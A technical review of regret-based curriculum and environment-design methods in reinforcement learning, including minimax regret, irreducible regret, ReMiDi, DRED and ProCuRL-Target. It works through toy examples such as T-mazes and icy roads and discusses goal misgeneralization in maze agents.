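Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of environments, the minimax regret equals the largest irreducible regret of any distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) proves a version for repeated choices between options whose rewards change over time, and calls the distribution with the largest irreducible regret the least favourable prior.

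The fruit game and the icy road provide a check. The road figures assume that the student sees no frost or other clues.

| Distribution | Average return if the hidden fact were known | Average return of the best single policy | Irreducible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple correct in 70% of levels (true odds) | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Apple correct in 10/13, or 77% (equilibrium) | 4.62 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
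| Apple correct in 90% | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Ice on 5% of roads (true odds) | 9.8 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Ice on 1/15, or 6.7% (equilibrium) | 9.73 | 6 | 3.73 |
| Ice on 50% | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The irreducible regret in the fruit game peaks at 30/13, the value found earlier by solving the game directly. In both games, the peak occurs when the two decisions are equally good on average, because knowing the hidden fact helps most then. An exact regret maximiser would therefore raise the share of icy roads only from 5% to 6.7%, just enough to remove the advantage of driving fast.

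In statistics, *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) uses the same worst-case distribution to work out how much a follow-up study would be worth. That makes sense for someone who can pay for the study and get the answer. A student in a T-maze cannot get the answer, so a generator that looks for the most valuable missing information only finds questions whose answers the student has to guess.

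### A die and its seed

As with the coin flip in the T-maze, chance adds regret only if its outcome is part of θ. Suppose the student names a number from 1 to 6, the environment then rolls a fair die, and a correct guess gives a reward of 6. Every policy averages a reward of 1, so the true regret is zero. In terms of the identity, knowing θ completely would not improve the student's guess, because θ does not include the roll.

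Now suppose the generator also controls the random seed, the starting number from which a program computes its "random" outcomes. The seed determines the roll, so each level has a fixed winning number. The best policy for that level names this number and earns 6. If all six numbers are equally common, a student that can't see the seed still averages 1, so the irreducible regret is 5.

Controlling the seed does not have this effect when the reward does not depend on the student's choice, as on the coin level. Knowing the seed then makes the reward predictable, but every choice still earns the same reward, so regret stays at zero.

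In a footnote, Monette and colleagues attribute regret stagnation to chance or partial observability without distinguishing the two. They say that if returns lie between 0 and 1 but cannot rise above 0.7, regret cannot fall below 0.3. But they define regret as the return of the best policy for the level minus the student's return. If chance prevents every policy from averaging more than 0.7, the best policy also gets 0.7, and a student that matches it has zero regret.

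The figure of 0.3 is correct if the limit comes from a hidden fact in θ. Suppose the goal is on the left in one level and on the right in another, and a sign points to the correct side in 70% of episodes. The reward is 1 for finding the goal and 0 otherwise. A student that follows the sign averages 0.7 on each level, while the best policy for each level ignores the sign and earns 1. The student's regret is therefore 0.3 on each level, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

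A generator that estimates regret can also get 0.3 from chance alone. On a level where every policy wins 70% of the time, MaxMC subtracts the student's forecast of 0.7 from the student's best past return of 1. The footnote's figure is then a common error in the estimate, since the true regret is zero.

### The case for keeping regret

Despite these problems, regret draws attention to rare levels where the student does the wrong thing, which a plain average does not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this against *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but acts as if it had a goal other than the intended one. In their main example, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese.

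The paper divides levels into two classes. On a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is best for the substitute goal (the corner) is also best for the true goal (the cheese). On a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is best for the substitute goal loses more than an amount C of the true reward. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share at deployment.

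The first theorem covers training that maximizes average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is at most ε, that policy may pursue the substitute goal perfectly and lose more than βC at deployment. A policy that fails on every distinguishing level loses at most α on average in training, which is too little to rule it out. For example, with α at 0.5%, ε at 1%, β at 100% and C at 0.8, a policy that is nearly optimal in training could lose more than 0.8 at deployment.

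The second theorem is that, if the student observes the whole level, a policy within ε of minimax regret is also within ε of the best average return at deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. Under this assumption, the irreducible regret of every distribution is zero, so the minimax regret is zero too. The policy's regret is therefore at most ε on each level, and so is its average regret. If the generator misses the largest regret by up to δ, the bound becomes ε + δ.

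Both theorems describe what training can produce, not what it usually produces. The second also assumes that the generator can build the rare levels and that the reward is correct on them.

### Cheese, dishes and keys

The experiments use three kinds of maze on a 13 by 13 grid, and the student sees the whole grid:

- In the first, the cheese is in the corner on non-distinguishing levels and anywhere on distinguishing ones.
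- In the second, the cheese lies on a dish or apart from it. Reaching the dish alone ends the episode without a reward.
- In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and only chests give a reward. Non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for themselves wastes time collecting too many.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0 and 1. They compared domain randomisation with Robust PLR and ACCEL, the replay method that also edits stored levels. Each replay method used two estimates of regret. One subtracted the student's latest average return from the highest return seen on the level, and the other used a search algorithm to compute the best possible return. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million for keys and chests, and the tests used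 256 distinguishing levels.

With domain randomisation, students pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish mazes. In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods produced students that pursued the cheese when distinguishing levels made up 1% of training, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the computed best return was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. Students that failed still did well on non-distinguishing levels and reached the corner or the dish on distinguishing ones, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn.

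In the dish mazes, domain randomisation with more than 200 million training steps gradually overcame the problem at a share of 0.1%. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps left it less robust than most regret-based methods were after 200 million. Generators that minimised the student's return did not help. For most values of α in the corner mazes, about 80% of the levels in their buffers were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly drawn non-distinguishing levels.

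In the keys and chests experiment, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated regret from the highest return seen so far. This was because students rarely happened to collect all three chests on a distinguishing level, so the estimate missed much of the regret on those levels.

Access to rare levels also affected the results. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When edits could move the cheese freely, ACCEL prevented the problem even at α = 0. The dish result also depends partly on the experiment's design. The observation contained six marks for the dish and one for the cheese, to encourage the wrong goal. With a single mark for each, all methods, including domain randomisation, were somewhat robust even when distinguishing levels were rare.

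These results are good evidence that selecting levels by regret can find rare, informative ones. But movement in the mazes is deterministic and the student sees everything that matters, so the experiments test neither of the conditions that make regret misleading. Determinism also helps the simpler estimate, because a policy in these mazes can always repeat the highest return seen.

### The bound when facts are hidden

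Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the second theorem to students that cannot observe the whole level. The shortfall at deployment is then at most

ε + I(Λ₀) − I(Λ_deploy),

where Λ₀ is the equilibrium distribution and Λ_deploy the distribution at deployment. They call the difference between the two irreducible regrets the *irreducible regret gap*. Given the link to decision analysis, it measures how much more the hidden facts are worth in the generator's worst case than in the student's actual work.

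In the fruit game, the gap is 2.31 − 2.1, or 0.21. This equals the minimax regret student's shortfall under the true odds, so the bound is tight. The student's regret is 30/13 whichever fruit is correct, so when the true odds lower the irreducible part, the shortfall grows by the same amount.

The T-mazes show how weak the bound can become. If the student will meet only ordinary mazes at deployment and one search policy can solve them all, the irreducible regret there is 0, but the generator's worst case is still 1. The bound then allows a shortfall of 1, but a student can't lose more than 0.9 in an ordinary maze, so the theorem guarantees nothing. One pair of T-mazes among the levels the generator can build is enough to cause this, even if neither occurs at deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a large gap undermines the guarantee, and suggest refining the minimax regret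 rule along the lines Beukman and colleagues propose.

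## Changing minimax regret so that learning continues (2024)

Beukman and colleagues keep the minimax regret rule for the levels with the highest regret and add a rule for the rest. Once the student has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, the generator loses access to the levels it used, and the game starts again on the remaining ones. The student may then change its behaviour only in situations that could not have arisen on the earlier levels. The final policy is a *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret* (BLP) policy.

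### Policies that tie

Let W be the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. A policy is a minimax regret policy if and only if its regret is at most W on every level.

A six-level game from the paper shows how much freedom this leaves. The student sees one of three observations and chooses action A or B, then the episode ends. Each observation appears in two levels, which have opposite best actions. The wrong action loses as much as the right one earns.

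| Observation | Reward for A where A is right | Reward for B where B is right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Third | 1 | 1 |

After the third observation the student can only guess, which leaves a regret of 1 on both levels, so W is 1. The figures for the first observation were calculated for this report from the published rewards. If the student chooses A with probability a, its regret is 1.4(1 − a) on one level and 0.2a on the other. Neither exceeds 1 if a is at least 2/7. The best choice is a = 7/8, where both regrets equal 0.175. But a student with a = 2/7 is also a minimax regret student, because its larger regret, 1, does not exceed W.

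At equilibrium, the generator draws only the two levels with the third observation, so the student gets no more practice on the other four. Beukman and colleagues note that chance and the student's initial weights typically determine which of the tied policies the student learns.

### The refined game

Let Θ′ be a set of levels and π a policy. A *realisable trajectory* is a history that can occur when the student follows π on some level in Θ′. The *refined game* under π and Θ′ has these rules:

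- The student must act exactly as π does after every realisable trajectory. After any other history it can do what it likes.
- The generator must choose from the levels outside Θ′, and it tries to maximise the student's regret there.

Suppose π′ is the student's policy at an equilibrium of this game. By a theorem in the paper, π′ has the same regret as π on every level in Θ′, and its largest regret on the remaining levels is no higher than π's.

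The proof has two parts. On a level in Θ′, a student that starts out acting like π reaches only histories that π could reach, so it acts like π throughout and earns the same return. On the other levels, the student can always keep π unchanged, so its best option cannot have a higher worst-case regret than π.

The full procedure repeats this step. Round 1 is the ordinary regret game. Each later round begins by adding to Θ′ every level that the previous round's generator drew with positive probability. By the *minimax regret refinement theorem*, the student still has a minimax regret policy after every round. Regret on levels in Θ′ stays the same, which was at most W, and the largest regret on the other levels does not rise, so regret cannot exceed W on any level. Each round uses at least one new level, so the procedure takes at most as many rounds as there are levels.

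The theorem guarantees only that the student does no worse. How much the student improves depends on how soon it can tell the remaining levels from the earlier ones.

### Two T-mazes and one ordinary maze

Take the two T-mazes with rewards of 1 and −1, and one ordinary maze with a reward of 0.9 at the goal. Suppose that after round 1 the student reaches the goal in the ordinary maze in 20% of episodes.

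| | T-maze, goal left | T-maze, goal right | Ordinary maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's probabilities, round 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Student's regret after round 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Generator's probabilities, round 2 | unavailable | unavailable | 100% |
| Student's regret after round 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ordinary maze looks unlike the T-mazes from the first step, so no history in it is realisable in them. In round 2 the student can therefore learn the whole ordinary maze from scratch while still guessing in the T-mazes. If it meets only the ordinary maze at deployment, it loses nothing. The bound in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* could not guarantee this for the student after round 1.

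Now suppose the ordinary maze begins at a junction that looks like the one in the T-mazes, and its goal lies far down the left passage. The student still has to guess at the junction. But a T-maze episode ends after the turn, so if the episode continues, the student must be in the ordinary maze and can act freely. If it turned right, it can walk back and still reach the goal. If a right turn ended the episode in the ordinary maze too, the student's regret there would stay at 0.45. No minimax regret policy could avoid this, because turning left more often would push the regret on one of the T-mazes above 1.

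The refined game can also make an arbitrary choice permanent. Suppose each arm of the T has an inner and an outer lane, and the student picks an arm and a lane in a single move. In the T-mazes the lane makes no difference. In a third level that looks the same, only the inner lanes lead to a goal, which is worth 0.9. Round 1 can produce a student that always takes the outer lanes, because its regret of 0.9 on the third level is below 1. Round 2 cannot correct this, because the student chooses its lane after a history that the T-mazes also produce. A different minimax regret policy, which guesses the arm and takes the inner lane, has no regret on the third level.

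Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that the refined game may not achieve the lowest possible worst-case regret on the remaining levels. They leave a stricter rule, *leximinimax regret*, to future work. It would break ties by the second-highest regret over all levels, then the third-highest, and so on.

### Why simpler rules fail

The paper gives a counterexample to the seemingly easier approach of demanding minimax regret after every history. There are two levels, A and B. The student first receives a signal that matches the level 99% of the time, then bets $100 on which level it is in. A student that bets on the signal earns $98 on average. Someone who knew the level would earn $100, so the student's regret is $2 on both levels.

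Suppose the student applies the minimax regret rule again after seeing the signal for A. Both levels are still possible, and the rule ignores how likely each one is. Betting on A could give a regret of 200, so under the rule the student bets at random, which gives a regret of 100 on either level. The same happens after the signal for B. A student that followed this rule would ignore a signal that is almost always right, and its worst-case regret over the whole game would rise from 2 to 100.

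The idea still fails if regret is measured from the start of the episode. Suppose two levels look the same at first, need different first moves, and can be told apart at the second step. By then only one level is possible, and the rule requires the student to have made the best first move for it. No policy can satisfy this for both levels. The refined game avoids both problems because it never changes a decision that affects the earlier levels.

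### Whose odds the student follows

BLP is called "Bayesian" because of another theorem, which states that after every history that can occur, a BLP policy makes the best decision for some belief about the level and updates this belief by Bayes' rule. The prior is the level distribution of the generator in the first round that can produce the history, and it need not resemble the ground-truth distribution.

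In the fruit game, the generator uses both kinds of level in round 1, so no later round can change how often the student eats the banana. Likewise, a BLP student would still guess in the T-mazes even if the goal were usually on the left at deployment. The refinement lets the student keep learning on other levels, but it doesn't correct the student's false odds.

### ReMiDi

The paper's algorithm, Refining Minimax Regret Distributions (ReMiDi), approximates the rounds with a series of Robust PLR buffers:

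1. Run Robust PLR on the first buffer for a fixed number of iterations (1,000 in the mazes) and treat the result as an equilibrium.
2. Start a new buffer. While the student plays a newly drawn level, repeat its actions in every level stored in the earlier buffers and compare the observations.
3. If the entire trajectory matches one from an earlier buffer, reject the level. Otherwise store it if its regret is high enough.
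4. When the student trains on a stored level, update the policy only from the parts of the episode that differ from everything in the earlier buffers.
5. Move on to another buffer after the same number of iterations, and stay with the last one until training ends. The maze experiments used four buffers of 256 levels.

In the theory, each round has its own policy, and the student switches between them according to its history. ReMiDi instead trains a single network, whose behaviour in the T-mazes can still change after updates on them stop, because training on other mazes changes the same weights. Occasional practice on old buffers might prevent this drift, but Beukman and colleagues chose the simpler version.

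The comparison in step 2 also takes a lot of computation. By the fourth buffer, the method must repeat each action on a new maze in up to 768 stored mazes.

It also relies on determinism, since in all the test environments the same actions on the same level produce the same observations. To handle chance, the paper suggests either making the random seed part of the level or learning a model of how likely the earlier buffers are to produce a given trajectory and treating unlikely trajectories as new.

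Adding the seed turns harmless chance into regret, as in the die example, and the paper does not discuss this drawback. ReMiDi could then reject the affected levels only if their trajectories matched stored ones. Suppose the student has to guess ten coin flips in a level and sees each result. The flips have 1,024 possible sequences, and a buffer of 256 levels can cover at most a quarter of them. At least three quarters of new seeds would pass the check, so levels that teach the student nothing could fill the next buffer as well.

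### Experiments with guessing levels

Each test of stagnation mixes levels that the student can learn to solve with levels where it has to guess. Beukman and colleagues scored levels by exact regret, except for the robots, where they approximated the best return. They ran the six-level game 50 times and every other test 10 times per method. In those other tests, they compared ReMiDi with Robust PLR and with a version of it that selects levels with low returns.

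In a first version of the six-level game, every level had its own observation, and a regret-seeking generator brought the student to zero regret on all six. In the version with shared observations, the generator soon drew only the two levels with rewards of 1 and −1. The student reached the lowest possible regret on those two but not on the other levels. With ReMiDi, the student reached the lowest possible regret for all three observations.

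**T-mazes.** The random generator produced a T-maze half the time and otherwise an ordinary maze with 25 wall tiles. It varied the outer walls of the T-mazes, so the buffer could fill with T-mazes that looked different but played identically. ReMiDi replayed T-mazes at first and then stopped, because every new one matched a stored one. Its students solved more of the held-out ordinary mazes than students trained with either alternative.

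In the blindfold experiment, the student's observations were all zeros in half of the mazes. Robust PLR again trained almost entirely on the levels with irreducible regret, but its students still solved many ordinary test mazes. The paper connects this to earlier research on agents that learn to navigate without sight. ReMiDi's students did better, but Robust PLR's result suggests that students can still learn something useful from levels with high irreducible regret.

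The student pulls one of 64 levers, and only one is correct. In half of the levels, the observation identifies the correct lever, and a correct pull earns 1 while a wrong one earns −1. In the other half, the correct lever is hidden, and the rewards are 10 and −10.

Guessing a hidden answer earns −9.69 on average, so its regret is 19.69. On a level with a visible answer, regret cannot exceed 2 even if the student always pulls a wrong lever. Both methods produced students that found hidden answers about 1 time in 64, which is the best possible worst-case result. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's students always pulled the correct lever. Robust PLR's students failed because they had almost never trained on such levels and their policy was effectively random.

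The larger rewards for hidden answers lead the generator to favor those levels from the start. If the rewards were 1 and −1 throughout, a student that guessed everywhere would have a regret of 1.97 on both kinds of level. Levels with hidden answers would then not produce more regret until the student started to improve on those with visible answers.

Four simulated robots had 100 time steps to walk forward. On ordinary levels, the generator disturbed them by multiplying each component of their actions by a number it chose. On the other levels, the robot had to guess the correct sign for one component of its action, and received a reward of 10,000 if it was right and −10,000 if it was wrong. The robot could tell from its observations which kind of level it was on. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return for walking without disturbances.

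| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 ± 2 | −19 ± 14 | 67 ± 19 | 126 ± 68 |
| Lowest return | −49 ± 4 | −16 ± 3 | 86 ± 15 | 148 ± 67 |
| ReMiDi | 257 ± 35 | 321 ± 16 | 193 ± 2 | 344 ± 21 |

ReMiDi leads by a wide margin on all four robots. Guessing the sign leaves a regret of 10,000, while even good walking earns only a few hundred, so a regret-seeking generator gained almost nothing by setting tasks that teach walking.

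The maze, lever and robot experiments don't compare ReMiDi with domain randomisation, which trains a student on randomly drawn levels without selecting among them and could have done well. Half of the randomly drawn levels in the maze and lever tests were ordinary, so they would have given the student plenty of useful practice. The experiments therefore show that ReMiDi repairs a fault in selection by regret, but not that the repaired selection is better than none.

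### Does the problem occur outside these tests?

Beukman and colleagues designed all their tests of stagnation to contain irreducible regret. Such regret has rarely held back learning in earlier benchmarks, but they expect it to matter more as estimates of regret improve and environments grow more complex. They argue in part that a poor estimate can hide the problem, because a generator that does not follow regret will not get stuck on tasks where regret is irreducible. The scores that Rutherford and colleagues examined in robot navigation could hide the problem in this way.

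Positive value loss is an inaccurate score, but it still favours the T-mazes. The newer estimate by Mead and colleagues, Maximised Negative Advantage, would favour them too. If we treat each maze as a single decision and assume accurate forecasts, it averages 0.5λ on a T-maze when the student guesses, and at most 0.225λ on an ordinary maze.

More accurate regret estimates don't necessarily cause stagnation when one policy can solve every level. Monette and colleagues trained students on ordinary mazes with exact regret as the score. On the solvable mazes where each method did worst, exact regret clearly outperformed all the other methods. The type of environment may therefore matter more than the accuracy of the estimate.

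The proofs also assume a finite number of levels and an exact equilibrium in every round, though training may not reach even one such equilibrium. Using ReMiDi requires knowing which trajectories the earlier levels could have produced. That is easy to check in a small deterministic simulator, but in other environments a learned model would have to estimate it.

### Shared support and SAMPLR

SAMPLR corrects the student's updates using the true odds, on the assumption that the same settings can occur in training and at deployment. Beukman and colleagues object that a regret-seeking generator can break this assumption by putting all its probability on levels with irreducible regret. If it draws only T-mazes, the student never experiences a history from an ordinary maze, so there are no updates to correct.

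Jiang and colleagues had stated the assumption, and they claim only that the student's decisions are optimal after histories that occur in training. The objection therefore limits their result but does not contradict it.

A stronger reply comes from their theorem on robust optimality, which compares the student with the best policy under the true odds. By that standard, a student that guesses between two equally common T-mazes has no regret. A generator that maximised this kind of regret exactly would switch from the T-mazes to any ordinary maze the student had not mastered. The objection therefore applies only to the original definition of regret.

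However, the published version of SAMPLR does not compute this regret. It still scores the T-mazes higher than an ordinary maze, so it would probably stagnate in this example too. Averaging many fictitious draws per step would lower the T-maze score below that of ordinary mazes the student solves about half the time.

SAMPLR still draws ordinary mazes among its new levels, but they help only if they score highly enough to enter the buffer. Letting the student learn directly from a few of these new levels would restore shared support and weaken the regret guarantee by a limited amount. If returns lie between −1 and 1 and 5% of training episodes use random levels, the theorem on two teachers allows the worst-case regret at equilibrium to exceed the minimum by up to 0.2. In the T-mazes, the guaranteed limit on regret would rise from 1 to 1.2, but the student would keep practising on ordinary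 mazes. Neither paper tests this compromise.

### Later work

Since 2024, researchers have cited stagnation as a reason to change the generator or the score more often than they have built on ReMiDi itself. Monette and colleagues, who include Beukman, reward the generator for spreading its choices. For their proof of convergence, they also require a minimum probability for every level in the buffer, so that no level's probability can fall to zero.

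Even if the generator spreads its choices, the student may get little practice where it needs it. Without the minimum, a generator that maximises average regret plus α times the entropy of its choices draws each level with a probability proportional to exp(regret/α). With α = 0.1, the two T-mazes and one ordinary maze, the ordinary maze gets 16% of the draws while the student always fails it, but only 0.2% once the student solves it half the time. In the 2024 paper, Beukman and colleagues argued that stronger entropy rewards would help, but that sampling would remain inefficient as long as the score does not reflect what the student can learn.

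Yuan and colleagues drop regret and score a level by how much a trial update on it changes the student's weights. The score is ‖w_new − w_old‖²/α, where w is the weights and α is the step size. It is meant to measure actual learning, but a T-maze would still score highly, because an update on either T-maze alone pushes the student towards that maze's correct arm. The pushes from the two mazes cancel out over time, but each level is scored separately. In a model where one weight sets the odds of each choice, a T-maze scores, for a guessing student, about five times the most an ordinary maze can score.

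*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes that a single policy can perform optimally in all environments. It looks for such a policy and counts a level as mastered once the student has no regret on it. A student that has to guess between two T-mazes can never master both.

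## Generating tasks from samples of the true distribution (from 2024)

SAMPLR and naive grounding both require the true odds of the hidden facts, which designers often don't know. They may still have real examples, such as the floor plans of a few hundred homes where a cleaning robot might work. *DRED* (data-regularised environment design; Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) uses such a sample to keep generated levels close to real ones.

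### Moss, lava and a hidden goal

The test environment is a grid maze whose goal the student usually can't see from the start. In "real" mazes, those from the distribution the student will face, moss is more common near the goal and lava far from it. Stepping on lava ends the episode without a reward, so a good student heads for moss and avoids lava.

The same simulator can also build mazes where moss has no connection with the goal. Earlier benchmarks treat every solvable level as part of the task, so a generator can choose such mazes. A student trained on them learns that moss is a poor clue, just as a driver who saw frosty verges beside dry roads would learn to ignore frost.

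Garcin and colleagues measure the harm with the *shift gap*:

ShiftGap = Σᵢ P_train(i) · Vᵢ − (1/|L|) Σᵢ Vᵢ.

Vᵢ is the student's expected return on level i, P_train(i) is that level's share of training, and L is the set of real training levels. Students trained with ACCEL, the replay method that edits stored levels, had a shift gap of 0.66. They averaged 0.27 on the real mazes, so they must have averaged about 0.93 on the mazes ACCEL chose, which were effectively a different task.

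### Memorising a small set

Training only on real levels avoids this problem but leads to memorisation. Students that practised on 512 real mazes, drawn uniformly, solved 99% of those mazes and 77% of new ones. According to Agents Lab's *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, closing this gap takes more than 10,000 training levels even in simple domains.

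A student can also learn false odds by memorising training mazes. If the first view identifies a training maze, the student can learn where the goal is and go straight there. At deployment, many mazes may share that view, so the goal could be anywhere.

Garcin and colleagues describe memorisation with mutual information, I, which measures how much the student's action probabilities reveal about which level it is in. They give this limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between the average return on training levels and on new ones:

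GenGap ≤ √(2D² · I / |L|),

where no expected return is further than D/2 from zero.

The limit fails with this definition of I. Suppose a student trains on 512 T-mazes with different wall colours, each with its goal on a random side, and the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, so D is 1. If the student memorises every maze, it earns 0.5 in training and averages 0 on new mazes, a gap of 0.5. But I cannot exceed ln 512, or about 6.2, so the limit is at most 0.16. A valid limit of this form must use the information that the policy contains about the whole training set, which can be far larger.

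The measure may still be a useful warning sign. Across the 16 Procgen games, its correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.6.

### Value loss as a filter against memorisation

The same paper uses mutual information to explain why PLR's absolute value loss improves generalisation. The student's expected return after history h on level i has two parts:

Vᵢ(h) = V(h) + vᵢ(h).

V(h) is the average over all levels that could have produced h, and vᵢ(h) is how much level i differs from that average. The network can predict the return on each level exactly only if it recognises the level. Its prediction errors then shrink on the levels it recognises, so PLR replays those levels less often, which limits further practice on levels the student has begun to memorise.

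To test the explanation, the researchers trained students on 200 levels of each Procgen game. They then used a simple classifier to predict the level from the student's internal representation. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. They also tried a score that directly favours levels that are hard to identify with the classifier. Returns in the table are percentages of the test return under uniform sampling.

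| Selection of levels | Classifier accuracy | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 49% | 153 | 100 |
| Absolute value loss | 35% | 170 | 130 |
| Hard to identify | 19% | 113 | 97 |

Selecting by value loss reduced memorisation and raised test returns. The direct score reduced memorisation further, but those students learned too little to benefit.

Chance weakens the link between value loss and memorisation. On the coin level, the loss does not fall even if the student recognises the level. If the level's seed fixes the flip, however, the student can memorise the result. Once it does, the loss falls and PLR replays the level less. A low loss does not prove memorisation, because it can also come from a skill that works on every level. In the Procgen runs, the correlation between value loss and mutual information was only −0.18.

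### How DRED builds and chooses levels

DRED adds new levels to the real ones. The main version uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress examples into numerical codes and rebuild them. It works as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder on the 512 real mazes, then fill the buffer with those mazes.
2. Pick random pairs of real mazes, take several points between their two codes, and decode each point into a new maze.
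3. Let the student play each new maze without learning from it. Store the maze if the student solves it at least once and its value loss is higher than the lowest among the generated mazes in the buffer.
4. Train the student on mazes from the buffer, then return to step 2.

The probability of each maze in step 4 is

P = (1 − ρ) · [(1 − η) · P_real + η · P_all] + ρ · P_stale.

P_real gives more weight to real mazes with high value loss, P_all gives more weight to high-loss mazes across the whole buffer, and P_stale gives more weight to real mazes the student has not played recently. In the experiment, ρ was 0.3 and η rose steadily from 0 to 1, so the student practised only on real mazes at first and still spent at least 30% of its practice on them at the end.

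The next table gives the share of mazes that students solved. The "unusual" mazes have between a fifth and half as much moss as the training mazes, and half of them also have more lava. The "large" ones cover nine times the area. The last column shows how much training differs from the real sample in how often each type of tile occurs at each distance from the goal, with 0 for a perfect match.

| Training method | New mazes | Unusual | Large | Divergence |
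|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRED with autoencoder | 95% | 87% | 46% | 0.11 |
| DRED with random edits | 89% | 80% | 34% | 0.16 |
| PLR, real mazes only | 79% | 45% | 10% | 0.29 |
| Uniform, real mazes only | 77% | 40% | 13% | 0 |
| ACCEL, starting from real mazes | 57% | 41% | 13% | 0.29 |
| Domain randomisation | 49% | 46% | 16% | 0.42 |
| ACCEL | 36% | 31% | 6% | 0.38 |
| Robust PLR | 29% | 19% | 2% | 0.46 |

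PLR's divergence shows that selection can distort the distribution even when every level is real. The bottom three methods did poorly partly because they had no access to the real sample.

The version with random edits is the most informative comparison because it differs from ACCEL with real starting mazes only in raising η gradually. It solved 89% of new mazes, compared with 57% for that version of ACCEL. Much of DRED's advantage therefore comes from practice on real mazes early in training, and the autoencoder adds a smaller improvement.

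The mazes contain a hidden goal and clues to its position, but movement is deterministic, so the experiment does not test the effect of chance. DRED also doesn't guarantee that the tasks it generates preserve the true odds. If 5% of real roads are icy, 9.5% of random pairs combine an icy road with a dry one, and the decoder determines how many of the roads generated between them are icy. Selection by value loss can then change the share of icy roads again.

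### Choosing tasks that help with a target

Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also start from a sample of the tasks that matter, but use it to decide which other tasks would be good practice. Their method, ProCuRL-Target, scores a practice task c together with a target task c′:

Score(c, c′) = Z(c) · Z(c′) · similarity(c, c′),

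Z(c) = [V(c)/V*(c)] · [V*(c) − V(c)].

V(c) is the student's expected return and V*(c) is the best possible. If success earns 1 and the best policy always succeeds, Z equals p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. This quantity, called *learnability*, is highest for tasks the student solves half the time.

The formula is derived from how much one update on c would improve the return on c′. For a small update, the improvement is roughly the step size times the inner product of the two tasks' gradients. Each task's gradient is the direction of weight change that raises its return fastest. In a problem with one decision between two actions, this inner product splits into the three factors above.

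The program draws pairs with probability proportional to exp(β · Score). It takes practice tasks from a uniform pool and target tasks from the target distribution. One experiment used 20,000 practice tasks and 400 target tasks. Similarity is exp(−d), where d is the distance between the two tasks' parameters.

The experiments covered five settings, including steering a point through a narrow gate, unlocking doors in a grid and walking over obstacles. ProCuRL-Target matched or beat every other method by the end of training in each setting. In a task that required reaching a position precisely, students that trained only on target tasks did worst. They received no reward until they succeeded, so training on exactly the right distribution gave them little to learn from.

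In the original formula, Z is correctly 0 on the coin level because V and V* are both 0.5. But V* is usually unknown, so the practical version replaces it with the highest return possible on any task. If that return is 1, Z becomes 0.25, its maximum. The similarity factor helps only if the coin level is unlike the target tasks.

Hidden facts cause a related problem. Two T-mazes that look the same but have goals on opposite sides give gradients that point in opposite directions. If 80% of target mazes have the goal on the left, an update on a maze with the goal on the right lowers the average return over the target. The exact inner product would be negative for that update, but the practical score uses exp(−d), which is always positive, so training on either maze appears useful.

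The method does not reproduce the proportions of tasks in the target distribution either. In the walking experiment, half of the target tasks had no obstacles, and the curriculum mostly left them out later in training. This is harmless in the paper's formal setup, where the student observes the task's parameters and has no hidden probabilities to learn.

### Mixing in unselected levels

A simpler correction is to fill part of each batch with levels that nobody has selected. If a share m comes from the true distribution and the rest from the generator, then

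P_train = m · P_true + (1 − m) · P_gen.

Suppose 5% of real roads have ice, a regret-seeking generator raises this to 40%, and half of each batch is real. The student then sees ice on ½ × 5% + ½ × 40% = 22.5% of roads. Including real roads reduces the error from 35 percentage points to 17.5, but some error remains because the generator's half still has the wrong odds.

Whether this is enough depends on what the student observes. The table uses the rewards and frost rates from the earlier icy-road example, where driving fast is better if the chance of ice is below 6.7%.

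| Real share of batch | Ice in training | Best in training with no clue | Chance of ice after seeing no frost | Best in training after seeing no frost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | slow | 12.9% | slow |
| 50% | 22.5% | slow | 6.1% | fast |
| 90% | 8.5% | slow | 2.0% | fast |
| 96% | 6.4% | fast | 1.5% | fast |
| 100% | 5% | fast | 1.2% | fast |

Driving fast is the best choice at deployment in both situations. A batch that is half real corrects the decision for a driver who can check for frost. If the driver can't check, more than 95% of the batch would have to be real, which leaves little of it for a curriculum.

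Mixing also keeps every real level in training, which restores the shared support that SAMPLR needs. It limits the importance weights too. If a fraction m of the batch is real, P_true/P_train cannot exceed 1/m, so no weight in a half-real batch is above 2. Using the weights would remove the remaining bias, but computing them requires the generator's probability for each level.

The unselected levels must come from the true distribution. Random levels are a poor substitute if the random generator's odds differ from the true ones, as they did in the moss mazes.

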